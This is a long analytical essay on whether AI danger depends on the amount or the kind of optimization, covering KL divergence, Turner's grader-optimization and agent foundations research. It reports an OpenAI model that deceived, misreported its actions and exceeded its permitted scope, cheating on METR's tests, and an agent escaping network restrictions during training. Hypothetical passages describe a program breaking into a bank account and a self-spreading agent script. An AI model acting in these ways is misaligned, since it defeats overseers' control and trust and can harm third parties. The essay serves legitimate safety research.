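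A useful limit may exist but be hard to find and bring very little gain. The theorem gives neither the right λ nor the size of the gain, and it lets us choose a favourable proxy. Like k, λ depends on the scale of the ratings, so its value can't carry over from one system to another. To find the best λ, a developer would have to measure the true reward at several levels of optimization, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold model standing in for it. This is difficult if optimizing to one of those levels would be catastrophic.

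Marklund and colleagues suggest keeping the reward open to correction instead. People could give feedback while the agent works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover this case, since they assume the designer fixes the reward in advance. They also don't directly cover a model that developers train with reinforcement learning and then release with frozen parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximizing a reward when people use it, though it might behave as if it were.

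## Does danger depend on how much a system optimizes or on how it does it?

Quantilizers, KL budgets and the parameter λ all limit how much a system optimizes, on the assumption that more optimization is more dangerous. The best chess engines beat every human player, but making them stronger hasn't made them more dangerous to people. A program that solves equations millions of times faster than a mathematician is also harmless. Some researchers conclude that danger depends on the kind of optimization, for example on whether the system acts on the world. Others reply that chess engines are safe only because chess is a small domain, and that strong optimization in a broad domain finds dangerous plans whatever kind of system does it.

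### The case for amount

The blogger Veedrac defends the second view with a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). A developer has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human. It lacks the features people usually fear, with no wants, no memory between runs and no idea of itself as a particular machine, and it can think coherently for only the equivalent of about ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each one, and runs that code.

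The model didn't need a hidden motive to write this script. Using a language model is an effective way to get things done, so the script is a good answer to the question. But the script has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, so a system that isn't an agent has written an agent. If the developer ran it, it might crash, or it might order a lot of paperclips. Or one of the programs it started might detect that the others are badly coordinated and write code to fix this. Later programs might improve that code until they spread across the developer's computers, even though the model inside them was no smarter than before.

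In the story the developer doesn't run the script, but safer requests also lead to trouble. When the model is forbidden to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. When it is asked only for advice about a paperclip factory, it helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology. Veedrac concludes that agency is mainly a way to use power and not a source of it, so a dog isn't dangerous just because it is an agent.

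A commenter objected that most extremely optimized results are harmless, since measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous technology, but the result is only a number. Veedrac replied that such a result is safe because its domain is so limited, and agreed that many targets are harmless, such as a dumpling that weighs exactly 1 kg.

This concession matters for any measure of optimization in bits. If the dumpling's mass could fall anywhere in a 1 kg range, hitting a target mass to the nearest microgram takes about 30 bits of optimization, far more than setting Yudkowsky's world-saving switch. Anyone who argues that danger depends on the amount of optimization therefore has to claim that the best answers to broad, open-ended requests tend to involve dangerous things.

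Another commenter offered a reason to believe this. Human life depends on a huge number of conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow ranges, and pushing one thing to an extreme usually pushes others out of their ranges. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how hard a system has to optimize before the harm begins.

One critic said the post reads more like a story than an argument, which seems fair. Each step could happen, but the story gives no reason to think the whole sequence is likely. However, developers now routinely let models run code the models wrote, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, so they already take the step that the developer in the story refused.

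### Solvers and actors

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. One is a solver, a program that solves a formal problem. For example, a linear program solver might find the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make with limited materials. The other is an actor, a system that reliably pushes its surroundings in some direction, as people do.

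A system can run an optimization algorithm without pushing the world in a consistent direction, and the reverse is also possible. If we connect a linear program solver to a robot's motors, we have no reason to expect its outputs to push the world anywhere in particular. But a simple learning agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked best will come to push its environment in a consistent direction, even though by Skalse's account it runs no optimization algorithm.

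Skalse thinks some arguments about AI risk depend on an unstated shift from one sense to the other. His example is a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about software that people use as a tool. Bostrom says that if such software plans its own search intelligently, its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. The premise is that the software is a very good solver, but the conclusion is that it behaves like an actor. Skalse knew of no good argument that becoming a stronger solver would make software behave like an actor.

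He asks us to imagine two computers. One solves very large linear programs quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The second isn't simply a more powerful version of the first, and it might even be worse at solving linear programs.

Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try many options and keep the best, while a control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. We can score a selection process fairly objectively by comparing its choice with a random one. To score the missile, we have to imagine the paths it didn't take and decide what it would have done without guidance.

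Many systems do both. A chess program searches through moves in its own model of the game, then plays one move that it can't take back. Demski points out that the search can only do as well as the model allows. Suppose a route planner finds the best of 1,024 routes on its map, but the route crosses a bridge that has collapsed. The search counts as 10 bits of optimization, but the route is useless for getting a van to its destination.

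### Can a solver turn into an actor?

One critic of Skalse argued that every solver is an actor, because a real solver runs on a physical computer that works by rearranging matter, and only good engineering keeps its effects inside the machine. Others replied that every computer gives off heat, but this doesn't make it an actor. An actor systematically brings about some state of its surroundings. A program that tries every route on a fixed map gets no feedback from outside, so nothing steers its side effects toward any result, however large the computer is.

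The critic is right that calling a program a solver doesn't prove it is safe, because the program might contain something besides a solver. That is a reason to inspect the program, but it doesn't justify treating all strong solvers as actors.

A commenter gave a better example of how a solver could affect the outside world. Suppose an AI looks for the program that will answer its question fastest, predicts how long each candidate would take, and runs the fastest. One candidate uses electrical signals in the computer to contact a nearby wireless router, then breaks into a bank account, buys better hardware and finishes the calculation on that. If this is the fastest program, a strong enough search will choose it, and the AI will change the world without having a goal about the world.

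The same commenter suggested scoring programs with a fixed formula that estimates their speed, much as computer scientists count the steps an algorithm takes. The program that buys hardware would then gain nothing from the purchase. So the problem arose because the score depended on what would physically happen and the AI could predict physical events well enough to use this. Skalse similarly said that an AI can contain an optimization algorithm without giving that algorithm access to everything the AI knows, and that whether the algorithm gets that access depends on the design.

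Other critics described less exotic ways a solver could become an actor or part of one. One agreed that a solver won't generally turn itself into an actor, but said that training can turn it into one, so the same network could be a solver early in training and an actor later. Another imagined writing the laws governing the world into a formal problem and asking a very powerful solver which actions would achieve some goal. Anyone who carried out the resulting plan would make the solver part of an actor.

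Skalse said he wasn't claiming that the change can never happen, only that people should notice when an argument assumes it. The examples support him, because each requires more than extra strength. It also needs a score that depends on physical events, a training process that rewards acting, or a person who carries out the plan. Strength then determines whether the system can take advantage of it.

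### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge made a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out the best answer each time it is given a problem, as a chess program does by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many problems and their solutions, then uses what it learned to answer new ones quickly. It is called amortized because the computation used in training is spread over all the later answers.

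Suppose a delivery company wants a program to choose its routes. A direct optimizer uses a map to calculate how long each route would take and picks the fastest. An amortized optimizer learns from routes that experienced drivers took. If the map wrongly shows a footpath as a fast road, the direct optimizer is more likely to send vans down it the more routes it considers. The amortized optimizer won't, because no driver went that way. But if a bridge the drivers used closed yesterday, the amortized optimizer will keep choosing routes that cross it.

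More computing power also helps the direct optimizer find routes that nobody has thought of, including bad ones, while it helps the amortized optimizer copy the drivers more accurately. Millidge argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution by its own score, while an amortized one only becomes a perfect model of its data. His example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. A better model would write what people today guess such a book might contain.

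He concludes that amortized systems are probably much safer, because their behaviour should stay close to what they learned and their abilities are less likely to jump suddenly. Their main danger is that they may misapply what they learned in new situations. For a direct optimizer of unlimited power, safety depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right.

Commenters objected that the safety comes from the data, not from amortization. Suppose the company has no drivers to learn from, so it generates random routes, uses the faulty map to find the fastest, and trains the amortized optimizer on those. The program now recommends the footpath without searching, because the company already did the search when it made the training data. One commenter argued more generally that with more computing power, developers would mostly give a learning agent more experience, and that the agent will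 learn to produce unwanted solutions unless its exploration avoids them.

The same amount of optimization can come from search when the model is used or from training beforehand. A developer could sample 1,000 answers to every prompt and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-1,000), or train a model to imitate those winning answers and sample only once. On familiar prompts, a perfect imitation would have the same KL divergence from the original model as best-of-1,000. On a new kind of prompt, best-of-1,000 would still select the highest-scoring answer, while the imitation's answer would depend on how its training generalized.

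Models that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length combine amortized and direct optimization. Training strengthens whatever reasoning earned reward, which is amortized optimization. When someone uses the model, it writes out possible approaches, checks them and drops some, which is closer to direct optimization. Millidge had already described step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimization. He also noted that powerful search within one pass through a network is difficult because the number of steps is fixed, but that a model can carry information from one pass to the next through the text it writes.

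The reassuring part of his argument applies less well to these models because they learn partly from their own attempts, which a program scores, and not only from what people have written. If the program accepts some forms of cheating, the training data contain successful cheating, like the vans on the footpath. This could have produced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests, though other explanations fit too.

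### Searching against one's own evaluator

The footpath causes trouble because the planner looks for whatever scores best on a faulty map. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner attributes this problem to a particular way of building agents, which he calls "grader-optimization". One part of the system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the system aims to find the plan with the highest grade.

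Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the two children behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, it gains more from finding plans that fool its mother, such as a persuasive argument that leads her to give a perfect grade.

A smarter grader doesn't necessarily help, because the proposer is trying to exploit it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a system as intelligent as the proposer, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the proposer.

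Turner doesn't object to planning itself. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is using that feeling to grade them, but isn't searching for the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling. Turner also accepts that searching for the top grade is fairly safe when there are few options. If a system chooses among ten buttons, a person can check all ten in advance. If it writes three paragraphs, or about 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 to the power of 4,700 possible texts, and nobody can check even a tiny fraction of them.

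Critics reply that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to generate those plans. If the system is intelligent, its few plans have already been strongly selected, and they will be bad if they were selected for the wrong thing. In the example of the child who cares about hard work, the mother may have instilled something slightly different from what she meant. Turner grants that this child can also be fooled, but argues that it isn't looking for ways to be fooled, which seems a real advantage. But his evidence is a detailed story about how such a child might think, and nobody knows how to make sure that training produces a system that thinks this way.

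*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) combines the two views in discussing "helper" models that train or check a more powerful system. The risk that the system exploits a helper depends partly on how the system optimizes. It is higher if the system has an incentive to exploit the helper, for example because the helper's scores are its training signal, and lower if the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. The risk also depends on the system's ability, which is partly a matter of how much computing it can use to find an exploit.

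### Four features that matter

Based on the arguments so far, the danger of strong optimization seems to depend partly on whether the system's goal concerns the outside world, whether the system can act on that world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it searches for whatever its own evaluator rates highest.

| System | Goal about the outside world | Can act on the world | Plans far ahead | Searches against its own evaluator |
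|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program solver | No | No | No | No, it can check its answers exactly |
| Chess engine | No | Only by playing moves | Yes | Yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes, one target | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Veedrac's text predictor, script not run | No | Only through its user | No | No |
| The same model, with the script running | Yes, paperclips | Yes | Yes | Partly, when it criticizes its own ideas |

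The chess engine has two of the most worrying features, since it plans far ahead and looks for the positions its evaluation rates highest, including any it rates too highly. But the worst result of such a mistake is a lost game. The missile does very little optimization, but it is dangerous because people built it to destroy things and it can reach them.

The model is the same in the last two rows, but the danger changes because somebody runs the script. This supports the view that the kind of optimization matters. Veedrac could answer that the model's skill produced the script, so strong optimization can create the features that make it dangerous. *Agents are dangerous*, a page on research into the foundations of agency, makes a similar point about agents. An agent can search over anything in its model of the world, so only that model limits its domain, and it can find ways to give itself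 more optimization power.

The two sides disagree mainly about this. More optimization can add a missing feature only if the options the system searches through include a way to get it. A linear program solver searches through lists of numbers, so it won't find a plan to buy computers however long it runs. A model that writes code and discusses how to run a factory has such plans among its options from the start. For systems like that, the amount of optimization matters a great deal, even though it is a poor way to compare them with a chess engine.

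### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers already treat a model's abilities and its willingness to stay within limits as separate questions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes both. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released that model, but later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

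OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it reported its work to users. According to Mint, it also relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

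Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and worse at staying within users' limits. A score for capability alone would have counted the model as an improvement, which supports the view that danger isn't a single quantity.

But it doesn't show that the amount of optimization is irrelevant. GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope. A model that gives up early seldom gets far enough to need a permission it doesn't have. Training for more persistence may therefore have caused some of the trouble, which would fit the argument that optimizing harder is more dangerous. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. The press reports,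 which rely largely on one interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, contain no figures that would separate the effect of persistence from that of other changes in training.

Ability also affects how much harm a lapse can do. A weak model that ignores restrictions may only waste time, while one that can develop cyberattacks could break into other people's systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

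OpenAI's response to another incident that month took both ability and access into account. On 20 September, an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to be working offline. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable systems. As described, the pause didn't cover weaker models that use tools or the most capable models working without them.

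## Has the search for a formal measure been worth the effort?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone calculated how many bits of optimization it could exert. Researchers have been proposing formulas for optimization power since 2008. To judge whether that work has been worthwhile, we need an idea of what a successful measure looks like, and temperature is a useful comparison.

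### How scientists came to trust thermometers

Early scientists couldn't check a thermometer against the true temperature, because thermometers were their best way of measuring it. In the 1840s, before scientists had settled what temperature is, the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so Regnault relied on those.

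*We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes what successful measures such as temperature and electric current have in common. The gaps between measured values stay the same under controlled conditions, and different instruments agree on them. In many cases, scientists then used the scale to discover things they had not known to look for.

The Rossi–Forel scale, an early earthquake scale, fails these tests. Its ten levels use criteria ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". We have no reason to think that the step from level III to level V is as large as the step from VII to IX, and the same earthquake gets different levels in different places. Bits of optimization have the second problem too, since the tidying robot scores 11 bits in one house and 1 bit in another.

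Shannon's entropy sets a higher standard because it gives a limit on compression that isn't obvious from the probabilities alone. If a source sends the letter A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, its entropy is 0.47 bits per letter, so any code that lets the receiver recover the message exactly must average at least about 470 bits per thousand letters.

These examples suggest four tests for a measure of optimization. It should predict something that isn't obvious from the probabilities and preferences we put into it. Independent ways of measuring optimization should agree. The measure should support theorems that people use, and it should change what somebody builds or decides.

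### Definitions that survive optimization

Wentworth made a well-known case for continuing the search in *Why Agent Foundations?*. "Agent foundations" is mathematical research into what agents, goals and optimization are. He begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. He wants definitions that don't break down when somebody optimizes against them, which he calls "true names".

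His model is *mutual information*, Shannon's measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signal by radio, so they make sure the leak has zero correlation with the signal. If the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper can still tell whether the signal is 0, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything about the signal from the leak.

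Wentworth thinks that a formal definition of optimization, which he calls its "true name," would let developers inspect a trained network and see whether it contains a learned optimizer with the wrong goal. He would test a candidate definition by proving, and confirming by experiment, that whatever fits it also has the other properties people expect. Physicists trust their definition of force partly because force so reliably equals mass times acceleration. Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without such definitions. Markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a theory of either. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and without a theory it is hard to know which parts matter.

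One commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. If we flip two fair coins three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those flips is 0.92 bits, although the coins are independent. Wentworth replied that a proxy can be slightly wrong as long as its error is small everywhere. If the proxy is always within ε of the true value, choosing the option with the best proxy score loses at most 2ε, because the proxy can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε.

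This helps with Garrabrant's typing error. The error makes a strong search choose the wrong end of the range, but both ends are almost equally far from the intended point, so the loss is only 0.002. The danger comes from a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, as when the agent gives its highest rating to a train crash.

Another commenter pointed out that a good definition protects against leaks only through the channels the engineers have thought of. Silencing the radio doesn't help if the device's case vibrates with the signal. Wentworth answered that a proof is still useful in this case, because if the device leaks after the engineers have proved that it can't, they know that one of their assumptions is false and can look for it.

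This is a good argument that a true name for optimization would be valuable, but much weaker evidence that one exists. Mutual information is a single example, and Wentworth chose it because it worked.

### The record so far

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel made the most direct attempt to do for optimization what Shannon did for information, but they proved that their six requirements lead back to expected utility. They presented this as negative evidence about the whole approach, said they didn't plan to continue for the time being, and invited others to take over. One explanation they offered is that utility functions might already be the "true name", or correct formalization, of optimization, since they measure it directly, whereas probabilities don't directly measure information. The other is that the true name might have nothing to do with utility functions, as Altair believes.

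The measures agree poorly. The formulas rank actions A and B differently by how much each optimizes, even though they all start from the same probabilities and utilities. Regnault's mercury thermometers also gave different readings at the same temperature, but they all read higher in a hot oven than in a warm one.

Formal measures have a better record on theorems. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers and Wentworth's result about optimization over a distance both concern amounts of optimization, though neither is easy to apply.

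Recent work on catastrophic risk uses Shannon's unit, the bit. Marklund and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much a proxy reward reveals about the true one. This is a lower limit on the number of bits the designer must supply, whether as code, labels or instructions. If the system learned its reward only from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, each choice would supply at most one bit. The 4 billion bits required in the earlier example would then take at least 4 billion choices, while Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 comparisons. Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, so it does not measure the agent's own power.

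### Does the number describe the optimizer or the observer?

Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He couldn't predict any of her turns, but he could predict that they would arrive. We could score the driver in bits by comparing her with someone who turns at random at every junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route reaches the airport, arriving scores 15.8 bits.

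Demski objects that this baseline is artificial. Yudkowsky knows that his friend is competent, so if he imagines her taking an unexpected turn, he still expects to arrive. To get the random baseline, he has to forget that she is steering but remember everything else about the car and the city. So he must already know where the agent is. Demski concludes that the measure can be used to check an agent that someone has already found, but not to find one.

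This is a serious problem for Wentworth's plan, because a developer looking for a learned optimizer inside a network doesn't know which part of the network to replace with something random. The problem matters much less to someone who wants to measure a robot in front of them.

Garrett Baker, commenting on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's project, objected that the measure seems to depend on what the observer knows. A programmer who knows exactly where her algorithm will end up would have to say it isn't optimizing. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts the world, which would be a strange foundation for physics.

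The usual reply is that being sure the tidying robot works doesn't lower its score, because the baseline leaves the robot out. Anyone who dislikes imaginary alternatives can run an experiment, leaving the same room in the same mess twice, once with the robot and once without. This seems to answer Baker in cases we can repeat, but it doesn't help much with an event that can happen only once, such as an AI system taking over the world.

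Another commenter thought that finding the right baseline was most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure should reflect this. But we can set the baseline probabilities only if we already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

One response is to replace the observer's probabilities with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whoever is looking at it, so a system could count as optimizing when its state gets simpler. But water in a freezer would then count as being optimized. That might suit a very general theory, but it is of little use to someone worried about AI.

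### Why developers use KL divergence

KL divergence does not account for goals, and it gives misleading comparisons between training methods. Developers of language models still use it every day, mainly because it is easy to calculate and they need it only for undemanding tasks.

The baseline is not in dispute, because it is the model before training, and the developer has a copy. Demski's problem doesn't arise, since the developer knows exactly what changed. The calculation is also simple, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it might write. The developer has the new model write an answer and looks up that answer's probability under both models. An answer that is e⁶ times as likely under the new model contributes 6 nats. The average over many answers estimates the KL divergence, and another team with the same two models and prompts will get nearly the same figure.

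Yudkowsky's measure is harder to estimate because it requires knowing the share of the old model's answers that are at least as good as the new one's. If that share is one in a million, someone has to draw and score about a million answers to find a single example.

KL divergence also does well on two of the other tests. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n correctly predicted results for far more draws than they had seen when they chose it. Developers also use KL directly in training, as a penalty. Its failure across methods matters little to them because they usually need only to compare two settings of the same method.

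Garrabrant's measure could improve this tool, because he counts only the smallest disturbance that would have done as well. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, raising the average by g standard deviations takes at least g² ÷ 2 nats of KL divergence, which is Aouad and colleagues' limit rearranged. Best-of-1,000 raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, which takes at least 5.25 nats. It used 5.91, so about 89% of its KL divergence was necessary. If reinforcement learning reached the same score with 50 nats, only about 10% would have been necessary. This ratio would quantify OpenAI's remark that not all nats are equal, though it depends on the bell curve holding for very high scores.

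### Altair and the Dovetail group

Altair still works on optimization and now leads a small research group called Dovetail. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on the group's approach, explains that the group defines optimization with orderings alone because a definition with fewer parts is easier to understand and a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems. The group hopes to prove general theorems that others can apply to particular AI systems, and it doesn't expect engineers or regulators to learn order theory.

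Progress was slow at first. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair reports spending part of a $60,000 grant on four fellows, who worked about 1,000 hours in total at $25 an hour. They wrote explanations of existing ideas and two posts with small original results. They wrote no papers because, Altair said, they hadn't yet found anything worth publishing. He wrote of himself: "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He thought three months was usually too short to make useful progress in this field.

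In 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave Dovetail a grant to hire more people (Dovetail, 2025), and theorems followed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (2025). Under the original theorem, if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a wide range of goals, we can work out how its world behaves by giving it carefully chosen goals and watching what it does.

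Suppose a button lights a lamp 30% of the time, and we want to infer that rate from the agent's choices. We offer it two goals. It can pull a red lever and then try to get at most k lights from 100 presses, or pull a blue lever and then try to get more than k. A good agent picks whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. When k is 29 it pulls the blue lever, and when k is 30 it pulls the red one, so the lamp must light about 30% of the time. Goals with more presses give more accurate estimates. Cifuentes proves that this also works for agents that choose partly at random, as long as they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and extends the theorem to worlds the agent can't fully observe.

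This connects being good at many goals with knowing how the world works, which is the kind of link between concepts that Wentworth asked for. But Cifuentes measures how good the agent is by its success rate relative to the best possible, not in bits of optimization. The fragile-value theorems, which two of the group's fellows helped to prove, need only a ranking of optimizing power. Most of the projects in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, a list from early 2026, are about world models and the structure of good policies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites Cifuentes, which is a small sign of interest from outside the field.

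In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that his work doesn't need experiments, because powerful agents don't exist yet and he thinks today's models don't show what he wants to understand. He compares his work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before modern computers. A critic replied that people and current AI models both act like agents to some extent, so a theory that describes neither is hard to trust. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Another commenter answered that many important ideas, including Einstein's and Shannon's, began with pure thought.

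The critic has the better case on measuring optimization. Gao and colleagues ruled out KL divergence as a general measure of optimization with an experiment that needed no theory of agents.

### Clearing up confusion

Some defenders argue that the search is useful even when it fails, because it clears up confusion. That is hard to check unless they say which confusion they mean, and *We are confused about agency* recommends being specific. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's proof offers a specific example. Before it, someone could reasonably have hoped for a formula that meets all six requirements and still reveals something new. Now anyone who wants a more revealing formula knows they probably have to give up one of the six.

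*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post from 2026, says that nobody has shown in principle why the field can't reach its goals, and that people just fail and leave. The proof is a small exception, because it shows the next person what not to try. Results like these are well worth two people's spare project and $24,000 of Dovetail's wages, although they are much less than Yudkowsky's comparison with Bayesian updating seemed to promise.

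### How institutions have judged the work

MIRI, where Garrabrant and Demski did much of their research, changed its strategy in 2024. It made informing policymakers and the public its priority, and its agent foundations team left to work independently. The leaders who had backed the team had become pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. Their doubt was about speed, so it would apply even if a true name for optimization exists.

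Altair partly agrees. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he says one more person would do more good helping to slow AI down than joining his field, though he thinks he is better suited to theory himself. Other funders have been willing to wait longer. A year after MIRI's change, the British agency was paying for Dovetail to grow, and in 2026 Dovetail was recruiting again for a fellowship on agent foundations and world models.
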